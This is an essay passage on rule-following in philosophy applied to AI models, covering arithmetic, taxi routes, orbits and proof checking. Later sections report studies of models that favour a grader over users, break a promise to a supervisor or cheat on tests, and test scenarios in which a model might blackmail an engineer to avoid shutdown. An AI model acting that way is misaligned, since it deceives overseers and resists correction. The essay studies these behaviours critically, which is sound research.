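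What happens after the sale could settle much of this. If people who bought wide, low piles run out of firewood in January and complain, they wanted a measure of quantity and had a bad one. If they lay the wood across a marsh to make paths, they may need to know the area it covers, which would make the method reasonable. If they leave the piles where they are and bow to the widest, the payment may be more like an offering. The sellers could say and do the same things on the day of the sale in all three cases, so consequences can help determine which activity this is and which rules apply to it.

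The choice between a strange rule of measurement and no measurement at all seems too narrow. To charge by area, the sellers have to find the area, and they could correct an apprentice who multiplied 3 by 4 and got 11. Cerbone would leave open whether they are even calculating. But if they do correct such mistakes, they are following a rule for setting prices, and they are measuring the ground the wood covers, whether or not they are measuring the quantity of wood.

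### Being able to count on the grocer

Kripke held that we may call someone an adder if her answers agree with the community's, and he also explained why doing so matters to us. A customer who asks a grocer for five apples expects him to count as other people do. If the bill includes 68 + 57, she expects him to get 125, and she may leave the sum to him. He might make a mistake or cheat, but if she believes he has mastered addition, she doesn't expect him to answer 5. Kripke observed that our lives depend on countless dealings like this one.

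This convincingly explains why people would want the concept of an adder, but not what adding is. A grocer might follow a version of quus that differs from addition only for bills above a trillion pounds. His customers would never lose money by it, and calling him an adder would serve all their purposes. Anyone who insists that he follows a different rule must appeal to something other than the usefulness of the description. Wittgenstein makes a similarly limited point in §324 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he asks what better justification than success there could be for a person's certainty that he can continue a series. Success may justify that certainty without making the continuation correct.

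The American philosopher Daniel Dennett connected usefulness and truth more closely. He described three ways to predict what a system will do. We can apply the laws of physics to it, assume that it will work as its designers intended, or treat it as having beliefs and aims and ask what it would be rational for it to do. The last method, which he called the intentional stance, is the practical one for a chess computer. An opponent could never calculate its next move from the physics of its circuits, but she can look for the best move on the board. Dennett held that if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the system really has beliefs, because having beliefs requires nothing more. A similar view of rules would be that the description "it adds" is true of a system when it predicts the system's answers.

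Dennett didn't think that every successful prediction justifies ascribing beliefs or desires to a system. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it wants to, but we could have predicted that without ascribing a desire to it. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compared a good ascription to a compressed description of data. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and "it adds" describes all of a perfect calculator's answers. For Llama3.1-8B, which got 98 per cent of them right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, we would need to add about 200 exceptions, but the description would still be much shorter than a list of every answer.

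Dennett also accepted that two descriptions with different exceptions may work equally well, and he saw no deeper fact that would make one of them correct. On this view, we need not always decide whether a model adds but sometimes makes mistakes, or perfectly follows a patchwork of shortcuts. That is sensible if we want to predict the model's answers, but less satisfying if we want to know why it gave them.

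### Luck and the wrong reason

Both claims about consequences have trouble with systems that succeed by accident. *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (Tanswell and Berg, 2025) describes a random number generator that happens to produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. Its output accords with "add 2", but it is not following that rule. Someone who guessed the rule after the first two numbers would have predicted the next five correctly. Dennett can still deny that the generator follows the rule, because he requires reliable prediction and the next number will probably break the pattern. He would be right, but his answer depends on what the generator would do, so his view also faces the difficulties about dispositions.

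The consequences in people's lives help even less in judging whether someone is following a rule. If a grocer guesses every total and happens to be right all morning, his customers pay what they owe and his books balance, just as they would if he had added up the prices.

A system can keep succeeding for the wrong reason much longer than it could by luck. Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s, answered sums by tapping his hoof. People could predict his taps very well by assuming that he could add, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer. Hans usually failed those tests. Pfungst found that Hans was responding to slight movements that questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

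A follower of Dennett can say that Pfungst found a better way to predict the horse, since his explanation covered the old successes as well as the new failures. But suppose that everyone who questioned Hans had always known the answer. The explanation that Hans could add would then have predicted all his answers as well as Pfungst's did, and it would still have been false. To find out which explanation is true, someone has to create the unusual circumstances in which the two predict different answers.

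### Taxi routes with detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, created such circumstances for networks that give directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They then trained transformers to continue lists of directions such as "north, east". One set of routes contained only shortest paths, another contained shortest paths found after varying the street lengths, roughly as traffic would, and a third contained random walks through the city.

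The models gave valid directions for 96 to 99 per cent of journeys absent from training, and 97 per cent of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal direction and let it continue from there. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

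| Routes in training | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths, varied street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The first of these models was trained on routes with about 38 turns on average. If each turn has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, the chance of at least one detour in 38 turns is 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32 per cent. About 31 per cent of the model's routes failed. If the test routes were of similar length, this rough calculation suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

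On an ordinary day, this model would have got a passenger to her destination, and she would have had good reason to say it knew its way around Manhattan. But its success depended on no streets being closed. The model trained on random walks coped far better with closures, but it had not learned a coherent map either. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted its directions, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. They also drew a map from correct routes to which they had added random errors at the model's error rate, and this map was much closer to the real one. The model's mistakes were therefore not just random departures from an accurate map, though for most purposes a passenger wouldn't have noticed the difference.

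These were small networks trained only on routes, so their failures don't show what the models of late 2026 can do. The method has lasted better than the results. In 2025, some of the same researchers applied a related test to planets.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. In Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, three of which left out the distance. When the program analysed the predictions of a comparison model that received the true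 masses and positions, it found Newton's law every time.

In the same paper, the researchers took models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board. Even when the reconstructed board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The models had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict moves. Their errors resemble the supposed mistakes of the man with the manometer, which made no difference to his predictions. But a model that keeps track only of legal moves would go wrong on tasks that require knowing more about the board, such as working out which player has more pieces.

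Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the orbit result depended heavily on the model's setup. The earlier model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and had to learn which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise in training so that the model would learn to recover from small errors. When they gave it only the last two positions, probes could read the gravitational force from its activity almost perfectly. When they gave it the last 100, probes could instead read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, as if the model were fitting a curve as Johannes Kepler did.

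The version that fitted ellipses made better predictions than the version that encoded Newton's forces, so someone who judged only by success would prefer it. Its rule is correct for these simulations, in which the planets do move in ellipses, but it is narrower than Newton's, which also covers a planet that a passing star pulls off course. Liu and colleagues suspect that the version with forces would predict such unfamiliar cases better, although their experiments don't establish this. They also relied on probes and did not intervene on the model to test whether it uses what the probes found.

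### Checking the proof instead of the prover

In the cases so far, people wanted to know whether they could rely on a system's next answer. When the answer is a mathematical proof, they can often check it directly.

Tanswell and Berg argue that we can't trust language models to prove theorems, however reliable the models become. A model learns from finitely many examples, so it may have picked up a deviant concept that nobody has noticed. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5. They therefore think a good record can show only that a model's proof is very probably correct. They compare this to the Miller–Rabin test, which can show that a number is almost certainly prime but doesn't prove it.

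The same doubt seems to apply to human mathematicians. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows that deviant concepts are rare among them and easy to correct, whereas models have already gone wrong in strange ways. This reply is reasonable, but it means the argument depends mostly on evidence about how models behave and very little on Kripke's paradox. That evidence can change as models improve.

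Their argument against human checking is more practical. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the creative work and a person watches for errors. Mathematicians know what kinds of mistakes their colleagues make, but a model's mistake could be anywhere in a text that reads like an expert's work. The rarer such mistakes become, the harder it is to stay alert for them.

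A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, and it doesn't lose concentration. Programs that do this include Isabelle, Coq and Lean. In 2008, Georges Gonthier described a proof of the Four Colour Theorem that Coq had checked. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours.

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. It would reject 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389 just as it would on line 1. Once Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is just as secure if the model that wrote the proof had a deviant concept of addition, or if a random generator of symbols produced it by luck.

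Tanswell and Berg anticipated this answer. They point out that a model may also have translated the theorem into Lean's language, and that the formal version may not match the original. It could be trivial or depend on an extra assumption. Someone would have to check for this, and because formal proofs are hard to read, Tanswell and Berg think the reverse centaur problem returns.

They are right about the danger, but they overestimate how much a person has to read. To rely on the result, a mathematician needs to check the theorem's statement, definitions and assumptions, but she can leave the proof to Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state (if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ), while its proof is very long. The worry is more serious for theorems that depend on many new definitions, because a subtle error in one definition could change what the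 theorem means.

Proofs by people can also fall short of certainty. One of Tanswell and Berg's own examples is the classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra whose proof runs to thousands of pages by many people. Mathematicians accepted the proof although they expected it to contain errors, because they believed experts could fix them. If Lean verified a model's proof of a theorem, and mathematicians had checked the formal statement, they would have at least as good a reason to believe the theorem, whatever concepts the model might have.

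Tanswell and Berg could still say that trust in a computer rests on experience and doesn't amount to *mathematical* justification. Critics raised the same objection to the computer-assisted proof of the Four Colour Theorem in the 1970s, but mathematicians have since largely accepted that proof. It is fair to want a proof to also help people understand why a theorem is true, but a reader can judge whether the text does this without settling what went on inside its author.

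A checked proof does not show that its author followed the rules of inference. Tanswell and Berg discuss a comparison between a written proof and a travel diary, which reports a journey that somebody planned and made. Someone who never left home could invent such a diary. The report would be false, but a reader could still check the route on a map and follow it to the coast.

Checking works when people can say in advance what would count as a correct result and can test a result more easily than they could produce one. A customer can add up a receipt again, and a navigation company can compare a model's route with a map before anyone drives it. But if a road closes while a passenger is in a taxi, she needs directions at once and may have no map to compare them with. She then has to rely on the system, so it matters to her whether it can find a way from streets that were not on the original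 route.

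## When the criteria disagree, and how they can be combined

The taxi model that learned from random walks nearly always gave valid directions, although it had not learned a coherent map. A passenger might say it knew Manhattan while a mapmaker disagreed, and neither would have the facts wrong. Similar conflicts arise over addition, where it is easier to see which criterion supports which verdict.

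### Five adders

The table below shows how five adders fare by each criterion. The lookup table is a printed list of sums with their answers. The network adds by a general method that no school teaches, such as adding angles, but its explanation is that it carries the 1. The pupil can explain column addition perfectly but often gets sums wrong. The examinee gives correct sums only because he wants to please his examiner.

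| Adder | Gives correct sums | One mechanism behind many sums | States the rule it uses | Recognises its mistakes | People can use its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | yes, if listed | no | no | no | yes, if listed |
| Pocket calculator | yes, up to 8 digits | yes | no | no | yes, up to 8 digits |
| Network | yes | yes | no, it describes another method | no | yes |
| Pupil | often not | partly | yes | yes | only after checking |
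| Examinee | yes, while the examiner wants them | yes | yes | yes | yes, while the examiner wants correct sums |

The lookup table and the calculator differ in what is inside, as the card box and the gear box did. There are 10¹⁶ sums of two numbers with up to eight digits. Listing them at one per second would take more than 300 million years, whereas the calculator needs only a small circuit for each column. A system that relies on stored answers can still count as following the rule. An adult who adds in columns remembers that 6 + 9 is 15, but she can also combine the few sums she remembers to work out one she has never seen, which the lookup table cannot do.

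The calculator has a suitable mechanism but no reason for its answers, and it wouldn't detect a worn part. Boghossian therefore says that it follows the rule only in a "subpersonal" sense. An engineer could know everything about the calculator and still be unsure whether to say that it "follows" the rule.

The network's description of its method doesn't match what it does, but that is a poor reason to deny that it adds, since people are often wrong about their methods too. Its strange method is also a poor reason, unless the rule is to follow the school procedure and not just to give the sum.

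The pupil has the opposite problem. If she gets each column right nine times out of ten, and her slips are independent, she will get only about 59 per cent of five-digit sums right. We would still say she knows the rule if she sees her mistake when someone points to the column. But an explanation can make up for wrong answers only up to a point. In §323 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who keeps exclaiming "Now I have it!" but can never show it in practice. A pupil who recited the rule but got every sum wrong would be in much the same position.

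The examinee passes every test his examiner is likely to set. To find out what is unusual about him, someone would have to persuade him that the examiner wants answers that are ten too low. He would then say that 36 + 59 is 85, knowing that it is 95. He follows the rule for finding a sum, since he has to work out 95 in order to say 85. But he doesn't follow a rule of telling people the correct sum, even if he has done so all his life.

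### A conversation from a list

The best-known argument about lookup tables concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass the test without any intelligence.

Only finitely many typed conversations can fit into an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one side's replies are sensible. A judge types a sentence, A, and a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is over. Block says this machine has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of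 the pun and put it on the list.

Block concludes that no amount of sensible behaviour, actual or potential, is enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces the behaviour. He uses an example to answer the objection that this adds a new criterion to a word we have always applied on the basis of behaviour. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Once we find this out, we stop thinking that he is a genius, but we don't feel that anyone has changed the meaning of "genius", because the concept always allowed for misleading performances.

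This reply is convincing, and it applies to addition as well. A shopper who learns that a boy reads his totals off a printed list will stop saying that he worked them out. But Block concludes only that some ways of producing the right behaviour rule out intelligence, not that intelligence requires one particular way. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds work quite differently from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. By the same reasoning, we can deny that the printed list adds without having to deny that a network that uses angles does.

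Block's argument is a weaker guide to what the right kind of process is. He says only that his machine lacks a certain "richness", which may have to do with applying general principles, and he admits he can't say much more. We can do better for addition, because Davies's test of whether one mechanism produces many answers separates the list from the calculator. The test doesn't settle some cases, such as a model that adds with a patchwork of shortcuts.

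### Setting the grader against the developer

Some language models resemble the examinee. In reinforcement learning, a program called the grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they and its users want, but it could instead learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody could tell the difference from the model's behaviour.

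*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate these motives. The researchers changed what models believed the grader prefers by training them further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. They didn't tell the models directly because a model may recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

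The researchers make two copies of each model. The documents for one copy might describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy reverse these preferences. Neither set of documents describes how AI models behave, so neither copy can imitate what it has read. Both copies then write programs, and the researchers compare how often each uses comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 10 per cent, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour.

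The documents need to describe two parties in conflict because models infer what one party wants from what another wants. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leaders would want to comply, and used comprehensions to please them.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders), and tested whether the gaps revealed which one. The gaps always identified the right party on short programming tasks. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues think its training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. That is plausible, but it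 leaves the method less well tested on conflicts between graders and users than on the other conflicts.

They then studied four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in the grader's favour grew on average as training went on, while the gaps between other parties changed little. The evidence for growth was mixed on some sets.

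A further test, about honesty, had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then choose between keeping that promise and completing the task. This time the documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Difference |
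|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only that copy might well have concluded that it followed a rule about promises. The other copy shows that the late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. This is evidence about what the model acted "because of", and researchers obtained it by changing a belief, much as they change a number inside a network in other experiments.

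The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may care about graders in one kind of task and not in another. Their method also cannot show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, just as the examinee may be fond of his examiner or only need the certificate.

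### Practising for the test

Training can also make a test less informative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's models from behaving badly in certain invented situations. In one, a model reads company emails showing that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of bad behaviour over three such tests was 22 per cent.

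They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting the temptation in situations much like the tests, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. Next they produced new examples by instructing a model to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. In these examples, the AI behaved well and discussed its values and obligations. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 per cent.

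In the most efficient training material, which was quite different from the tests, a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of the situations that resembled the tests. The most important step in preparing it was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

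They also ran a separate automated audit, which looked for bad behaviour in a wider range of situations. Of the models they compared, the one trained on advice did best in this audit. Training on situations like those in the tests improved the test results without reducing bad behaviour in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It had been trained on situations like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

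Similarly, if a class has practised last year's exam questions, a good mark on similar questions is weaker evidence that the pupils understand the subject. The results also show that training on explanations changed what the model did, so stated reasons had a role here that they lacked when Claude explained its addition.

A model that had learned what Anthropic approves of might also do well in both the tests and the audit, so good results don't show that the model acts *for* the reasons it learned to give. To find out whether it does, researchers would need something like the contrast between grader and developer. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why their methods work, and that the models may still do harm in some situations.

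### One criterion, or all of them

Each criterion has implications that almost nobody would accept if we make it decisive, which is the simplest way to resolve conflicts. If regular behaviour is decisive, a printed list of sums follows the rule for addition. If internal structure is decisive, we can't explain why the same answer is a mistake in a gear box with a worn tooth but correct in an identical trick box. If a stated rule is decisive, a pupil who recites the rule but gets every sum wrong is following it, and Ginsborg's child, who counts by twos but couldn't say what she is doing, is not.

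Someone who favours one criterion can accept these verdicts. A behaviourist could say that the list follows the rule, and that this only sounds odd because we are used to adding being done by things with brains. This is consistent, but it makes the word "follow" less useful, because we would need another word for what the calculator can do and the list can't.

The opposite policy is to require all the criteria together. Anyone who meets them all is surely following the rule, but the policy's main fault is that it excludes too many ordinary people who follow it too. Suppose that nine out of ten competent adders meet each of the five criteria, and that meeting one criterion doesn't affect the chance of meeting another. Only about 59 per cent of them would then meet all five. The criteria tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher, but fluent adders who can't explain their method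 would still fail. It is sensible to be this strict when wrongly trusting someone could be disastrous, as in choosing who checks the dose of a dangerous drug, but being turned down for such a job doesn't show that a person can't add.

### Props and overlapping threads

Perhaps no single feature is common to everything that follows a rule. In §66, Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common. Many involve winning and losing, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it again isn't trying to win. Board games resemble card games in some ways, and card games resemble ball games in others. He calls these similarities "family resemblances", because some members of a family may share a build and others a gait or eye colour, with no one feature common to them all. He also compares the concept of number to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres, none of which runs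 its whole length.

Names can work like this too, as with the speaker who kept using "N" after part of his description proved false. Another example in §79 is "Moses", which might mean the man who led the Israelites through the wilderness, or the child whom Pharaoh's daughter took out of the Nile. A speaker has never decided how many such descriptions could be false before he would say that Moses did not exist. Wittgenstein says the speaker has a series of props ready and can lean on one if another is taken away. He adds that a name without a fixed meaning is still useful, just as a table is still useful when it sometimes wobbles because it has four legs instead of three.

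On this view, a system follows a rule if it meets enough of the criteria, and none of them is essential. This fits the way people talk about adders much better than requiring all the criteria does. But it is hard to say how many are enough. If any three of the five are enough, sixteen combinations qualify, and two adders could qualify with only one criterion in common. The choice of three would also be arbitrary.

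Another problem with counting criteria is that some of them overlap. An adder that gives correct sums will nearly always give sums that people can use, so it gets two points on the printed list for one achievement. We could give the criteria different weights, but we would need a reason for those weights, and a list of resemblances doesn't provide one. Wittgenstein wanted to show that we can use a word perfectly well without a strict definition, not to offer a scoring system. He would probably have said that in some cases of conflict there is no answer until somebody draws a boundary for the word.

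### Criteria that further facts can overturn

Another option is to treat all the criteria as defeasible. Correct answers then justify saying that a boy can add, unless we discover something like a hidden list. As Hertzberg recounts, Gordon Baker argued in 1974 that Wittgenstein's notion of a criterion had begun a revolution in the philosophy of language. Baker wanted to base a theory of meaning, Constructive Semantics, on this notion, but he hardly mentioned criteria in his essays from the 1990s.

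Crispin Wright had also defended such a view before he came to doubt it. Wright (1984), in *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, lists five features that most interpreters gave to criteria:

- Someone who sees that the criteria for a claim are met can thereby know that the claim is true.
- The criteria are necessarily good evidence for the claim, and this fixes what the claim means.
- A claim usually has several criteria.
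- Whether they are met is a public matter.
- Further information can always overturn the judgement.

He argues that it is unclear how the last feature can be combined with either of the first two. His example is Jones, who sits miserably in a dentist's waiting room with what he says is an infected tooth. Normally this would be a good reason to believe he has toothache. But suppose many people had been faking toothache, perhaps to get out of compulsory games. We might then hesitate about Jones, even if we had no particular reason to think he was faking. So whether his behaviour is good evidence depends on how common faking is, which is a fact about the world and not about the meaning of "toothache".

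When few people had calculators, a page of correct arithmetic homework was good evidence that a child could add. Now that most households own several devices that can add, it is much weaker evidence, although the meaning of "add" has not changed.

One reply is that a criterion can fail sometimes but not always. In §345, Wittgenstein notes that people sometimes disobey orders, but that if nobody ever obeyed one, the concept of an order would have lost its purpose. Similarly, the idea of faking toothache makes sense only if people who behave like Jones often do have toothache. Wright considers a reply of this kind and rejects it, because a criterion can lose our trust without failing every time, or even most of the time.

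He seems right that meaning alone can't guarantee that a piece of behaviour is good evidence. But calculators haven't broken the link between adding and correct sums. A teacher who distrusts the homework still treats correct sums as evidence of adding, so she sets more and watches the child do them. Calculators have only changed how often homework is done in the normal way. Anyone who defends defeasible criteria then has to explain what "normal" means, and Boghossian's argument about dispositions suggests that no complete list of normal conditions is possible. A teacher can judge the child's work without such a list, but a theory of meaning like Baker's may need one.

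McDowell made a different criticism of defeasible criteria in 1982. Suppose that two teachers each see a child produce a page of correct sums. One child did them himself, and the other copied them from a hidden screen. If both children met the criterion, and the teachers have nothing else to go on, the first teacher is no better placed than the second, who is wrong. It is then hard to see how the first teacher could *know* that her pupil can add. McDowell's solution is that only the first child met the criterion, while the second merely seemed to. On this view, the first teacher saw a child adding, even though she could have been fooled on another occasion.

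This is a better account of knowledge, but it gives a teacher little help in working out which situation she is in, because both look the same to her until she finds the screen. She could say that the second child met the criterion and the screen overturned the judgement, or that he never met it. The choice makes little difference to what she does next, since in either case she needs to know what to look for.

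### The moving line between criteria and symptoms

A ground for a judgement can be a criterion, and not just a symptom, even though any ground can mislead us. Wittgenstein argues in §354 that experience teaches us that it rains when the barometer falls, but does not teach us in the same way that it is raining when we feel wet and cold and see drops. Our senses can deceive us, but we then have a false appearance *of rain*, and its being an appearance of rain depends on a definition. Similarly, a child with a hidden screen gives a false appearance of adding, rather than of spelling or singing, because producing sums is part of what "adding" means.

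Wittgenstein says that the line between criteria and symptoms keeps moving, which makes it look as if there were nothing but symptoms. The shift he describes in §79, from an observed accompaniment to a definition, could also happen with networks. Engineers who now say that a network "has learned addition" usually mean that it gets new sums right, and they treat a common mechanism inside it as a sign that it will keep doing so. If such mechanisms became easy to find, engineers might start using the phrase to mean that the network *has* the mechanism, and correct answers would then be a symptom.

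The same network could count as having learned addition before such a change and not after it, or the reverse, even though the network itself stayed the same. Two engineers who disagree about whether it has learned addition may therefore know different facts about it, or they may use different criteria. Hertzberg points out that settling on a criterion is often a way to find out whether two speakers mean the same thing by a word.

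### Criteria that depend on the question

It may also be reasonable for different people to draw the line in different places at the same time. In §182, Wittgenstein sets exercises about fitting, being able and understanding. He asks when we say that a cylinder fits into a hollow one, and whether we say so only while it is inside. He also asks how we would establish that an object had changed its weight at a particular time when it was not on the scales. In a third exercise, someone knew a poem by heart yesterday but no longer knows it today, and Wittgenstein asks in what kind of case it would make sense to ask when the person stopped knowing it.

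The question about the poem would not matter to most people. But if an actor forgot his lines, and his understudy was available until six o'clock, the manager might well want to know whether the actor had already forgotten them by then. She would have to rely on whatever evidence there was, such as whether he got through a rehearsal at five. In §69, Wittgenstein says that we can draw a boundary for a special purpose, as we might define a pace as 75 centimetres, but that people could measure in paces before anyone had defined one.

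The same applies to people and machines that add. A shopkeeper who buys a calculator needs only correct totals. A teacher deciding whether a pupil is ready for subtraction also wants to know how the pupil got her answers and whether she can find her own mistakes. An engineer who plans to use a network on longer numbers than anyone has tested should care most about its mechanism. If an accountant has given a client a wrong total, a court may need to know whether the accountant believed it.

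People may choose the purpose that gives them the verdict they want. A company that sells a network could say that, for its purposes, the network follows the rules of accounting, when the company has shown only that the network did well on a test it had been trained for. A description can also serve every purpose and still be false, as in the example of the grocer who follows a version of quus.

Both objections have force against the claim that purposes decide what is *true*, but much less against the claim that purposes decide which question someone is asking. Once the engineer has asked whether the network has a mechanism that will work for longer numbers, her wishes don't affect the answer. The grocer's customers can truly say that he gives the right total for every bill they will ever pay, but the further claim that he would do so for every possible bill is false. So this approach seems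 sound as long as people say which question they are answering. It also fits well with defeasible criteria, because someone's purpose helps determine which circumstances count as normal and how hard she should look for a hidden list.

### Adding up the evidence

Some of these questions have definite answers that are hard to find. For these, we can treat the criteria as evidence and calculate how likely each answer is. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a network has a general mechanism for addition or only a collection of shortcuts. She starts out thinking the two are equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1.

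She first tests the network on longer sums than it met in training. Suppose that 90 per cent of networks with a general mechanism would pass this test, and only 10 per cent of those with shortcuts. A pass is then nine times as likely if the network has the mechanism. This number is the likelihood ratio of the result, and she multiplies the odds by it. Next she intervenes on the part that seems to do the adding, to see whether many answers shift as she predicts. If 80 per cent of networks with the mechanism would pass and 20 per cent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 4. When the network passes both tests, the calculation is:

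1 × 9 × 4 = 36, so the odds are 36 to 1

36 / (36 + 1) ≈ 0.97, or about 97 per cent

She may multiply the ratios like this only if the tests are independent. That means that, among networks with the mechanism, those that pass the first test are no more likely than the rest to pass the second, and likewise among networks without it. Suppose that her second test had been another batch of long sums. A network whose shortcuts got it through the first batch would probably get through this one too. If 80 per cent of such networks would pass again, compared with 96 per cent of those with the mechanism, the ratio is only 1.2:

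1 × 9 × 1.2 = 10.8, so the odds are 10.8 to 1

10.8 / (10.8 + 1) ≈ 0.92, or about 92 per cent

Repeating the test has hardly raised her confidence above the 90 per cent she had after the first batch. If she had ignored the overlap and counted the second batch at its full ratio of 9, she would have got odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99 per cent.

Practice for a test has a similar effect. If training on similar sums raised the pass rate of networks with shortcuts from 10 to 60 per cent, the ratio for passing the first test would be only 90/60, or 1.5. The calculation also works when the tests disagree. If, without that training, the network passes the test on long sums but fails the intervention, the second ratio is 20/80, or ¼. The odds are then 2.25 to 1, and she should be about 69 per cent confident that the network has the mechanism.

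All this assumes there is one hidden fact for the tests to detect. Leaving aside the cases in between, the network either has a general mechanism or it doesn't, and a better experiment could show which. Likewise, the examinee either would or wouldn't give a wrong answer to please his examiner.

With the calculator, by contrast, we already know what it answers, how its circuits work, and that it can't state a rule or recognise a mistake. Suppose someone put these facts into the calculation and concluded that there was a 69 per cent chance that it follows the rule for addition. It would be hard to say what the other 31 per cent was a chance of, since no further experiment on the calculator could change the figure. If the criteria help to fix what "following a rule" means, and they conflict over the calculator, there may be no further fact about whether it follows the rule.

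Reporting which criteria the calculator meets is then more informative. It gives correct sums up to eight digits, it does so by one mechanism, and it has no grasp of the rule as a standard for its answers. Wittgenstein remarks in §79 that we may say what we like, provided that it doesn't keep us from seeing the facts. A reader of the report may call this following a rule or not, but if she then trusts the calculator with a nine-digit sum, she has overlooked the eight-digit limit.
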